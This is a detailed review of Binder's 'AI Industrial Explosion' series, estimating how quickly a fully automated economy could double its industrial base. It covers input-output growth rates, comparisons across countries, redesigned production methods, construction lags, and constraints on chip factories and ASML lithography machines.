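One further correction doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, to allow for poorer ores and costlier energy. Another accounts for delays in delivering equipment and finishing buildings by assuming that equipment takes an average of one month to become productive, and structures six months.

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
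|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing priced | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Final doubling time | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Part 1 takes its main range, 0.59 to 0.95 per year, from the last two columns.

The correction for mining and fuel seems too small if the economy gives up fossil fuels. Binder also calculates the growth rate with an all-electric energy system at projected 2030 costs. Under emergency use and before any delays, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, both well below the 0.70 in the table. An economy that ran on clean energy at those costs would therefore grow more slowly than the bottom of the main range, unless it kept its machines running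 for longer. Binder acknowledges that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

### Which industries would dominate

The fastest-growing economy would look very different from the present one. Part 1 gives these shares of total output:

| Industry | Share in 2017 | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
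| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Machinery's share grows most, to 16 times its present level, because every industry, including machinery itself, needs machines. The percentages are rough because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal as the mix of industries changed.

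The result therefore depends heavily on construction and machinery. If robots were poor builders, the calculation would lose construction, its largest industry.

### The same calculation for other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in case the United States had unusually favourable recipes. The data cover 2018 and divide each economy into 45 industries. Two results are clearly unreliable. Ireland's rate of 1.14 reflects multinational companies that book profits there but own little equipment in the country, and Britain's 0.92 comes from faulty capital figures. The other 16 countries average 0.54 per year, which means doubling in 1.3 years.

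| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 years |

The American rate is 0.54 in this coarser data and 0.61 in the detailed tables. Binder attributes the difference to the coarser data averaging slow-copying industries together with fast-copying ones. Adding a similar amount to the other countries' rates would put the typical rate near 0.6.

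The check makes it unlikely that the American result is a fluke, but it uses the same equation, so it shares any flaw in the method. The spread between countries also suggests that errors in the inputs could plausibly put any one country's rate off by a few tens of per cent. The calculated rate for French industry is 1.7 times that for German industry, which is hard to believe given how similar their factories are. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two countries' statisticians value capital.

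Nobody has yet applied this method to China, the world's largest manufacturer and top producer of machinery and metal. Binder's Part 3 reports that tables for developing countries were not detailed enough to use, and suggests that such countries could have higher rates because they use more labour and less machinery. If that holds for China, leaving it out makes the estimate too low.

### Weak points in the data

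The calculation fixes every industry's recipe as it was in 2017, which probably makes the estimate too low, because an economy with cheap machine labour would choose different recipes. Companies chose the 2017 recipes when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought a lot of machinery to save labour. Part 3 applies the free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the growth rate has more than halved since then. As rich economies have become better at saving labour, they have become worse at copying their own capital.

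A related problem is that the tables describe the average existing plant, while growth depends on new ones. New plants could do better than average. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant (Part 3). But new plants can also do worse, because companies have already taken many of the best ore bodies, ports and dam sites.

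The way Part 1 values old equipment could cause a larger overestimate of growth than those poorer sites. It uses official figures for capital after depreciation, in which a machine that has lost half its value counts as half a new machine. Many old machines and buildings still do nearly all the work of new ones. Where that is true, a new factory costs more per unit of output than the tables imply, and the calculated growth rate is too high. If, for illustration, new plant cost 50% more than the tables imply, the one-machine formula, with 7% of capital wearing out each year, would give a rate under emergency use of about 0.5 instead of 0.79.

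The stock of capital also excludes inventories. An economy that doubles its factories has to double the steel, parts and half-finished goods moving between them. Part 3 accounts for this with a delay for materials in transit and in production.

Using dollars instead of tonnes and kilowatt-hours does not change λ as long as all buyers pay the same price for each good. If the price of energy doubled throughout the two-industry example, λ would still be 0.85. In practice, buyers pay different prices. A smelter with a long-term contract usually pays less for electricity than a small workshop, so each dollar it spends buys more energy.

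Broad categories are a more serious weakness. The official figures for capital cover only about 70 groups of industries, so a maker of machine tools gets the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of its group. This seems to matter little on average, since merging 398 American industries into 45 changed the growth rate by only 11%. But if one indispensable product, such as the machines that print patterns on advanced chips, took years to multiply, the figures for a broad machinery category would not show it.

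Wear has little effect on the growth rate because b, the output per unit of capital, is many times larger than d, the depreciation rate. Official depreciation rates depend on a machine's age and not on how hard it works, so the calculation assumes that running a factory day and night causes no extra wear. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, Part 1 estimates that the growth rate would fall by 2.5 percentage points under emergency use and by 9 points at 168 hours a week. The doubling time would lengthen by less than two weeks in either case. The one-machine formula gives similar differences when 7–8% of the capital wears out each year, which is plausible for a mixture of equipment and buildings. Official depreciation also includes some obsolescence, the value old machines lose when better models appear, and this part would disappear if technology stood still.

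The two largest of these errors, the cost of new plant and the choice of recipes, partly offset each other. A doubling time of one to two years seems well supported for a fully automated economy that already has the right mix of industries. The data are not good enough to distinguish a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

### Hanson's 2001 model and other estimates

Part 1 describes its result as in line with earlier estimates, but those estimates give it less support than their agreement suggests.

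The oldest is by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), adapted a standard growth model so that computers could take over human jobs. In the simplest version, output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital and M is computers that assist workers. (A here is a single number and has nothing to do with the input-output table of the same name.) The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them, and companies start buying those machines once they are cheap enough.

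Hanson chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. In his model, general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years. Before machines replace workers, this economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

That looks close to Binder's result, but the growth comes from somewhere else. Once machines do all the work, the growth rate in the model is

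(g + 0.27 × p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27),

where g is the growth of general technology and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The figure 0.27 combines the exponents for labour and computers. With g = 0.01 and p = 0.35, the result is 0.45. If computer prices stopped falling, p would be zero and growth would drop to 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, exactly what it was before machines took over. Almost all of the acceleration comes from cheaper computers.

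Binder's calculation, by contrast, includes no technical progress. Output keeps growing because doubling every input doubles output. Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%, and accumulation alone cannot sustain growth. Hanson also assumed that capital never wears out and takes no time to build. The two models therefore estimate different things, and their similar doubling times are largely a coincidence.

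Hanson's result is also very sensitive to its inputs. Raising the exponents by 20% brings the doubling time below six months. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour retains an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months. In a version where technology improves with experience, a small fall in the share of human labour is enough to make growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Still, the model independently shows that ordinary economic assumptions can produce doubling times of a year or two once machines replace workers.

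Trammell and Korinek's work is mostly theoretical and does not measure a growth rate, but one of their cases allows a rough comparison. They suppose that land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income and that automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth then rises more than tenfold. Their formula gives a factor of about thirteen, which would turn growth of 2% a year into about 27%, a doubling every 2.6 years. As in Hanson's model, technical progress drives that growth, because machines alone cannot make up for a fixed supply of land.

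Forethought's estimate is the closest to Binder's, though Binder helped suggest its method. Forethought's ratio for manufacturing gave 0.49 per year before wear. Its broader ratio for all American business gives 0.59, or about 0.5 after subtracting 7–8% for wear. Binder's 398-industry calculation gives 0.61 for the same situation, with free labour and factories running as they do now. Part of the difference comes from shifting output towards industries that copy themselves quickly. Simple arithmetic on official totals therefore comes within about a fifth of the full calculation, so a serious mistake in the matrix algebra is unlikely.

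An engineer who commented on Part 3 estimated that a machine shop staffed by people would also take about a year to copy itself. The estimate is crude and ignores the mines, mills and power stations that supply the shop, but it does not rely on national accounts.

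## Redesigning production for speed with existing technology

Companies designed the American factories of 2017 for expensive labor and cheap borrowing. For example, a $100,000 machine that replaces one worker, who costs $70,000 a year, is worth buying because it costs only $15,000 a year to own, with interest at 5% and wear at 10%. In a fully automated economy that doubles every year, a company would do better to add another robot than to buy that machine. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do the worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, or $5,600 a year. The machine would cost $79,000 a year to own, because the interest rate in von Neumann's model equals the growth rate, which would be about 69%.

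An economy that could choose its methods again would therefore grow faster than one stuck with those of 2017, which is why Binder calls the one-year doubling conservative. Part 3 of the series estimates how much faster, first with four changes to the 2017 recipes and then, separately, with older recipes brought back. It assumes no new technology beyond full automation.

The starting point is a growth rate of 0.68 per year, or a doubling time of 12 months. This assumes that factories run day and night except for maintenance (the "emergency" level of use). The rate accounts for the cost of robots and computing, and for construction and delivery delays, which reduce growth more as the economy speeds up. It is higher than the 0.59 at the end of Part 1 mainly because it leaves out the correction for costlier mining and fuel.

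### Offices, cabs and canteens

Businesses make many purchases only because they employ people. A mining company, for example, buys lunch for its miners, rents offices for its managers and pays for payroll software. Binder goes through every row of the tables and removes such purchases, along with capital of the same kind. This eliminates all offices and shops but keeps warehouses. Some buildings and vehicles are necessary for production but cost more because people use them. Binder takes 10% off these to account for things like toilets, locker rooms, car parks, driver's cabs and dashboards.

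These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year and shorten the doubling time to nine and a half months. The largest savings come from office space, owned or rented, followed by management and administrative services.

Binder is more confident in this change than in the other three, with good reason. Most rows are easy to classify, and the calculation uses data on how much office and warehouse space each industry has. The calculation is weakest for lawyers, accountants, consultants and head offices. Much of their work is managing staff, but a company run by AI would still need audits and a strategy, so Binder removes a fraction of these services, which he calls a crude estimate.

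### Running every plant nearer the best

Plants in the same industry produce very different amounts from the same inputs. AI managers could perhaps bring the average plant closer to the best.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) measures this gap in 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile got about 1.6 times as much output from its combined inputs as one at the 25th. For output per hour of work, the ratio was about 2.6. Much of the difference between good and bad plants is therefore in how well they use workers, and saving labour is worth little once labour is cheap.

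Binder's figures come from the same official data, so they confirm the size of the gap but are not an independent test of whether AI could close it. Bloom and colleagues (2019) attribute about a third of the spread to management, research, computing and worker education, all of which AI could plausibly supply. Closing a third of a 90th-percentile plant's lead over the average would raise output by about 12%. Binder assumes half of the improvement saves only labour and half saves every input equally. The extra growth is modest, and nearly all of it comes from the second half.

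Even 12% is uncertain, because the official figures measure output as inflation-adjusted revenue, so a plant can look productive just by charging more. The ratio of 1.6 was almost the same in 1987, so three decades of competition and better software have not narrowed the gap. Either ordinary managers cannot copy what the best plants do, in which case AI might help a lot, or much of the gap comes from things that nobody can copy, such as a good location.

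Binder assumes a uniform 10% gain outside manufacturing, where evidence is thinner. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* now also covers retail, but an economy built to copy itself would have almost no use for shops. Similar data for construction and mining would be far more useful.

### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

In an economy that doubles every year, it is better to build machines cheaply and replace them often than to build them to last 30 years. By the time a 30-year machine wears out, the economy will be a billion times larger, and the machine's output will have been a negligible share of the total for most of its life.

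Two hypothetical machines each produce $70,000 of output a year after running costs. One costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while the other costs $50,000 and lasts three. Output that arrives later is worth less, because output available today can go into new machines that multiply in the meantime. If the economy doubles every year, output a year from now is worth half as much as output today.

| | 30-year machine | 3-year machine |
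|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Present value of output at 5% interest | $1,088,000 | $195,000 |
| Present value of output if the economy doubles yearly | $101,000 | $88,000 |

At 5% interest, the durable machine is a much better purchase than the cheap one, returning almost $11 per dollar spent compared with about $4. When the economy doubles yearly, the durable machine barely covers its price, while the cheap one returns $1.77 per dollar. At that growth rate, seven-eighths of the value that even an everlasting machine could produce comes in its first three years. Replacing the cheap machine every three years is also affordable, since ten in succession have a present cost of only $57,000.

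The two machines are equally good value when the economy doubles every three years. If all capital could be rebuilt on these terms, the growth rate in this example would rise from 0.70 to 1.38 per year, and the doubling time would fall from a year to six months.

Real equipment is much harder to redesign for faster production. Foundations have to carry a given load, power lines have to carry a given current, and furnace linings have to survive the heat. Aircraft need safety certificates. Some goods could be easier to redesign, such as solar panels, which could be made thin and last only a few years.

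Binder estimates the trade-off by assuming that companies already choose the cheapest designs at today's interest rate. Suppose a building costs $100 and loses $3 of value a year. At 5% interest, spending 1% less on it saves 5 cents of interest a year. If the present design is the cheapest, that cut must add about 5 cents a year in wear, or companies would already have made it. At 70% interest, the same cut saves 70 cents a year and still adds only about 5 cents in wear.

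This reasoning shows that companies would move towards flimsier capital, but not how flimsy it could become. Binder considers the formula's optimal designs very unrealistic, so Part 3 limits the reduction for each type of capital. The highest limit is a factor of 1.6, for broadcasting and wireless equipment, so no type of capital can achieve the halving in the example above. Reductions within these limits, with no other change, raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85. Half of the gain comes from factories and other non-residential structures.

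Little evidence supports the limits. Anthropic's AI model Claude listed the main components of each good, judged which ones had room for redesign and picked a number. Binder says no measurements support these numbers but considers the total more reliable than the individual limits, because the core of most goods has to meet fixed requirements that leave little room for redesign. But if Claude's limits for buildings are generally too high, the total will be too high as well, because buildings contribute the most. Binder also reports a more cautious case with a uniform 10% reduction, which seems safer to use until engineers have studied actual designs.

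One topic Moorhouse lists for the interview with Binder is why "cheap, disposable, infrastructure" suits a fast-growing economy. The argument for it is sound, but nobody has answered the engineering question of how cheap infrastructure can get before it stops working.

### More labour and less machinery

If machine labour costs a twelfth as much as human labour, producers should use more of it. A workshop could use simpler machine tools and have robots load, adjust and unload them.

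How much producers would change their mix of labour and machinery depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix responds to the relative price of the two. An elasticity of zero means producers never change the mix. With an elasticity of 1, halving the relative price of labour doubles the labour used with each machine. In general, if labour becomes cheaper relative to machinery by a factor of p, labour per unit of machinery rises by a factor of p^σ, where σ is the elasticity.

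Binder takes the elasticity from studies of manufacturing plants. One of these, Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), estimates 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole, counting both changes within plants and shifts of output between them. If the price of labour fell to 8% of its present level, labour per unit of machinery would then rise by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9. High interest rates also raise this ratio by making machinery more expensive. Binder calculates that half of all industries would cut their machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and that half would more than double their use of robots and computing.

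A footnote in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* lists other economists' estimates, from 0.78 to 1.6, which would make the change larger. The broadest review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after the review corrected for weak methods and for journals' tendency to publish large results. At 0.3, the same fall in the price of labour would only double the amount of labour used with each machine. Binder's figure lies between these two averages, but the corrected one deserves more weight, and it would make this channel considerably weaker.

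The larger problem is that all these studies observe modest wage differences. They may show how a plant responds when wages rise by a tenth, but they provide very little evidence of what it would do if labour became twelve times cheaper. Some processes have no labour-intensive version, since extra workers cannot replace an aluminium smelter's electrolytic cells. Others may have one that no company has considered in a century of rising wages. Binder says the figures for this channel should not be taken too seriously and treats them as a sign that the effect could be substantial.

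The gain also depends on machine labour being as cheap as Binder assumes. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, they would do a worker's job for about 80% of the present wage, and high interest rates would be the only remaining reason to use less machinery.

### Bringing back older methods

History is a better test, because producers once actually used more labour and less machinery. America's maximum growth rate has fallen by more than half since 1947, and the fall remains when Binder removes offices and other human overhead from every year's table.

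Most progress in manufacturing has saved labour by adding machinery. In Binder's illustration, a steel mill from 1947 employs fifty workers, while one from 2017 employs five but needs much more machinery per tonne of steel. The newer mill is better when workers are scarce, but the older one is better when robots are plentiful, because the same investment buys more steelmaking capacity.

The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. American companies had built little during the Depression, so much of their equipment in 1947 was probably old. Official figures mark down old equipment, which makes 1947 capital look smaller and the growth rate higher. The 1947 data also use the mix of buildings and equipment from 1963. On the other hand, the 1947 table has only 192 industries, and coarser tables tend to give lower growth rates.

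An automated economy could make steel in one era's way and machine tools in another's, rather than use 1947 methods for everything. To test this, Binder imagines five islands, each running the American economy of a different year: 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, and it ships them to the rest. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. Each has to supply its own construction and business services, because a 1947 building is too different from a modern one to count as the same product.

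A computer program then searches for the combination of islands and industries that grows fastest. Each island has to use its own recipe in full, so a 1972 aluminium smelter, for example, comes with 1972 construction methods and 1972 law firms.

Of the 398 industries, 97 make products that Binder considers comparable across at least some of the years. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Comparisons in physical units are less reliable when the product's quality has changed, and the least reliable comparisons use sales adjusted for inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017. In the fastest-growing combination, heavy industrial materials tend to come from the oldest tables, machinery tends to come from the 1987 table, and little comes from 1972.

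With only the most reliable comparisons and human overhead removed, the economy grows at 1.12 per year and doubles in about seven months. With all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived capital, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84. Binder leaves out the elasticity formula here because the old recipes already reflect the effects of using more labour.

The exercise is cautious in that no island can combine an old furnace with a modern control system. But it is also too generous, because the program picks whichever recipe looks cheapest and so favors data errors that understate costs. If five tables recorded the same true cost, each with a typical random error of 10%, the lowest of the five would on average be about 12% too low. This problem is worst for the comparisons based on inflation-adjusted sales. The calculation also treats the removal of pollution-control machinery added since 1947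 as pure gain.

### How the estimates combine

Part 3 puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The rates below all assume emergency use, paid-for robots and computing, and delays as short as those of today's fastest projects.

| Methods used | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Human overhead removed | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
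| All four changes, Binder's central durability assumption | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| All four changes, durability at Claude's limits | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, human overhead removed | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last two rows are alternatives to the elasticity formula, so their gains do not add to those in the two rows above them.

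Industry has used the 2017 and historical recipes at scale, but nobody has ever run flimsier factories or the labour-heavy recipes that the elasticity formula predicts. Use at scale is therefore evidence for only some of the methods in the first three parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, although Part 4 cites it as the reason for confidence that they are physically possible. Two of the redesigns rely on neither of the untried methods. Removing human overhead alone gives a doubling time of 9.5 months, and combining that with older methods for the most comparable goods gives 7.5 months. Four or five months is possible, but only if the weaker comparisons and the guesses about durability are roughly right.

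*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, considers still faster growth plausible, with the economy doubling every month or so, because factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months. A single factory may manage that by buying materials and parts from others. But American manufacturing as a whole takes about two years to add value equal to its own capital, so the claim does not carry over to an entire supply chain that has to double at once. Making the machines smaller might speed up copying further, but none of Binder's four changes does this.

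Doubling every 4 to 8 months is also a maximum rate, for an economy in which people consume nothing. With Part 1's illustrative level of consumption, doubling takes roughly 7 to 14 months.

Energy could matter even more. Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new methods. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* found that switching to nuclear power or to solar panels with batteries would cut the growth rate by about 40%. If growth in the redesigned economy fell by the same proportion, the best-supported rate of 1.12 would drop to about 0.64–0.71, and output would again double about once a year.

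## Construction times and delivery delays

A factory that takes a year to build produces nothing during that year. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but if output doubles every few months, it ties up steel and machines that could have multiplied several times over. Binder calculates that the shortest delays builders have achieved lower the growth rate of today's methods from 0.79 to 0.68 per year.

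### The delay equation

Suppose that an economy with no delays would grow at a rate b, after allowing for wear. Let τ, the lag, be the time between committing materials and the finished capital starting to produce. The capital that starts work today comes from output produced τ years ago, when the stock K was smaller. The stock therefore grows at

dK/dt = b × K(t − τ).

If growth is steady at a rate λ, the stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives the equation in Binder's Part 3:

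λ = b × e^(−λτ).

Because λ appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is by trial. With b = 1 and a lag of half a year, setting λ to 0.8 makes the right side 0.67, so 0.8 is too high. Setting λ to 0.6 makes the right side 0.74, so 0.6 is too low. The two sides agree at 0.70.

| Growth rate without delay (b) | Doubling time without delay | With a six-month lag | With a three-month lag |
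|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months (λ = 0.70) | 10 months (λ = 0.82) |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months (λ = 2.65) | 2 months (λ = 3.8) |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks (λ = 5.7) | 4 weeks (λ = 9.4) |

With a six-month lag, making machinery a hundred times as productive makes growth only eight times as fast. In the bottom row, the capital stock grows 17-fold while a new factory is under construction, so the factory is small compared with the economy when it opens.

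As growth speeds up, shortening the lag therefore becomes more effective than raising b. With a six-month lag and b equal to 1, doubling b raises the growth rate by 61%, while halving the lag raises it by 16%. With the same lag and b equal to 100, doubling b raises the growth rate by 18%, while halving the lag raises it by 65%.

An industrial base can double in weeks only if the construction and delivery lag is also short. With a three-month lag, doubling every week would require machinery to produce its own value in new machinery every two minutes.

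### Why the lag is about half the building time

Builders commit materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is even, the first steel is committed six months before completion and the last fittings just before it, so the average lag is three months. The six-month lag for structures in Binder's Part 1 therefore corresponds to a construction time of about a year.

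The rule of half works well when the economy doubles about once a year. At faster rates, the materials used early in construction add more to the effective lag, because they could have multiplied many times before the building opened. In an economy that doubles every six weeks, a one-year build has an effective lag of more than eight months.

A delay of τ years between paying for capital and using it acts like a rise in its price by a factor of e^(λτ), where λ is the interest rate or the economy's growth rate. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years adds about 10% to the cost of a machine. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same wait makes the machine about five times as expensive. Investors would therefore favor quicker projects, even if they used more materials.

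### How long factories take to build

Binder's benchmark for fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, built in 168 days, or about six months. However, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that these were working days, so the time from permits to finished plant was about eight months. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019) cites Tesla's own figure of ten months until the plant was ready for production.

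Tesla's Shanghai car plant took a year from groundbreaking to regular operation. Tesla later built a battery plant in the same district in nine months, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). Its earlier battery factory in Nevada took twice as long as the car plant to start production, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020).

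Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to cut this to three to six months. Even six months would be less time than Tesla took in Shanghai. Such speeds may still be achievable, since robots could also work on many parts of a building at once, but the records do not yet show that they are.

Data centres can be set up faster if the building already exists. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had set up its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days. It put the computer in a disused appliance factory, and other companies had already made the chips. A country doubling its whole industrial base would also have to construct the buildings and make the chips.

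Power plants usually take longer to build. A large gas-fired plant takes two to three years, and a nuclear reactor takes five or more, even in China. If the economy doubled every year, materials committed on the first day of a five-year project could have multiplied 32-fold elsewhere by the time it finished. If spending were spread evenly over the five years, the delay would make the reactor about nine times as expensive. Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 per year for an economy running on nuclear power, but leaves out this delay, so the true rate would be lower unless builders became much faster.

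### Permits and order queues

Part of the time between deciding to build and opening is spent on permits and administration, not physical work. Binder removes all of this time, assuming that an economy trying to grow as fast as possible would not wait for them. Whether governments would allow that is a political question. Permit delays also tie up fewer resources than construction delays, because a company waiting for approval has not yet used much steel or concrete.

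Binder also leaves out order queues. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one because factories have a backlog of orders. During most of the wait, the materials for that transformer are still free for other uses. In an economy where every industry grows at the same rate, transformer factories would expand along with demand and the queue would disappear.

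Leaving out queues is right when estimating a maximum growth rate. But a long queue is a sign that suppliers have not expanded quickly despite strong demand, which suggests the first few doublings could be hard.

### Steps that chemistry and physics set

Some construction steps take time no matter how many robots are available. Concrete hardens through a slow reaction between cement and water, and engineers usually specify the strength it must reach by 28 days. Builders must dry and heat furnace linings slowly, because trapped steam would crack them. Operators of chemical plants have to condition the catalysts before a plant can run at full output.

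Making the goods takes time too. Binder's Part 3 uses these figures for present methods:

| Product or process | Time to make |
|---|---|
| Refined oil | hours to a day |
| Iron and steel | 3 days |
| Aluminium, cement | 1 week |
| Most manufactured goods | 1–3 weeks |
| Curing of precast concrete | 2 weeks |
| Drugs grown in cell cultures | 1–2 months |
| Advanced chips | 3 months |
| Power transformers | 3 months |
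| Aircraft | 9–12 months |
| Ships | 12 months |

Most of these times are short compared with a year, so they barely affect an economy that doubles annually, but they matter more for one that doubles monthly. The delays add up as ore becomes steel, steel becomes parts, parts become a machine and the machine goes into a factory. Even if a machine could produce ten times its own value a year, the economy could double monthly only if the average lag were about eight days or less. Making and shipping the parts alone would usually take longer than that.

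Designers can avoid some slow steps. A steel frame needs no curing, and a factory can cast concrete parts while another crew prepares the site. Binder assumes that AI would cut most production times to a third but leaves the times for concrete curing and cell cultures unchanged. The threefold cut is a guess, which seems reasonable where goods spend most of their time waiting between machines but less so where a reaction determines the production time.

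Wood shows how much one slow input can matter in this kind of model. Binder assumes 90 days for wood, enough to cut and mill standing trees. Assuming a year instead changes the growth rates calculated with older production methods by 0.15 to 0.45 per year. The model has to use wood in the same amounts as past industry did, whereas a real economy could build with steel or plastic, so this change is better evidence of the model's rigidity than of a limit on growth.

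### Why chip factories take years

Advanced chips are the hardest case because their factories take a long time to build and to reach full output, and depend on machines that few companies can make. Chips are also hard to do without if AI runs on them.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, covers about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits. Japan was fastest, at 584 days. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

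A factory's size made little difference to how long it took to build. The largest Chinese chip factories, those able to start at least 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a month, took 655 days on average, slightly less than the average for all Chinese chip factories. An economy short of chips could therefore build bigger factories, or more of them at once, without necessarily waiting longer for each.

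More recent figures from Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip factories, put the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan, Semiconductor Digest reported. In the United States, permits and design take 14 to 20 months and construction takes 24, according to 3DTested's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Construction takes 16 months in Singapore and Malaysia. Exyte attributes the gap between the United States and Taiwan partly to permits and partly to American builders not working around the clock.

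VerWey's data conflict with Exyte's account of Southeast Asia, where the average of 781 days was the longest of any region. Exyte may be describing the best recent projects or counting to a different end point. By either estimate, the physical work would still take well over a year if permits were abolished.

Robots might considerably shorten the time it takes to install equipment in a large plant. Such a plant can contain 2,000 machines, with more than 50,000 pipe and cable connections between them and the building. Many crews could install these in parallel if skilled labour were unlimited.

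Reaching full output is harder to speed up than construction. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to raise its output. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that there were "no shortcuts", the chip-industry site SemiWiki reported. New production lines make many faulty chips, and engineers find the causes by changing one step and testing the results. A wafer takes about three months to pass through every step, so some of these tests take months. Better sensors and simulations could reduce the number of tests, which would help more than adding workers.

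TSMC's own expansion in Arizona has been slower still. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that its first factory there was increasing production by July 2026, after five years of construction. The second was due to receive its equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027.

Elon Musk hopes to beat these times with Terafab, a joint venture between SpaceX and Tesla that aims to produce chips in volume in 2028 and eventually to make enough each year to use a terawatt of power. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). A veteran chip analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected the project to take five to ten years. If Terafab meets its target, that would suggest Wei's timetable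 reflects industry practice more than physical limits.

### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each one fills 40 freight containers.

ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 a year in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of ASML's call with investors, puts growth in 2026 at more than 45%, a rate that would double output in just under two years.

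By October 2026, ASML no longer expected the planned increases to meet demand (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Chipmakers were already trying to order machines for 2029 and 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*). Musk says that suppliers including ASML will speed up deliveries to Terafab (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*), but moving one customer up the queue does not increase the number of machines.

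ASML's plans show how quickly a company that relies on human workers, and whose suppliers do too, expects to expand during a boom. They are good evidence that advanced chip production will not double every year in the late 2020s, unless upgrades to existing machines or better chip designs make up the difference. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly ASML could expand if it and its suppliers were fully automated.

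### Would chips hold back everything else?

Readers raised this problem in the comments on Binder's Part 1. One thought that cutting-edge chips might be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be tricky, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

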